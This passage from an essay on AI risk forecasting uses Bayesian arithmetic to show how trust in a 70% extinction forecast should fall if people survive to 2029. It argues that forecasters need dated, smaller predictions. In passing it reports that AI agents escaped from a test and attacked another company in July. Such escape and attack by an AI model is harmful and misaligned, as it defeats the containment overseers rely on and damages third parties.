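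Marcus Williams's reported 70% forecast of extinction does have a deadline. Suppose there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and people are still here at the end of 2029. An observer who had trusted Williams and someone who said 1% equally should then lower her trust in Williams to

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.99) = 23%.

People who forecast only extinction can only lose credibility, because nobody would be left to credit them if they were right. To gain credibility, they also have to forecast smaller events by a stated date, such as AI agents escaping from a test and attacking another company. That happened in July, so anyone who had given it a high probability in 2025 would have gained some.
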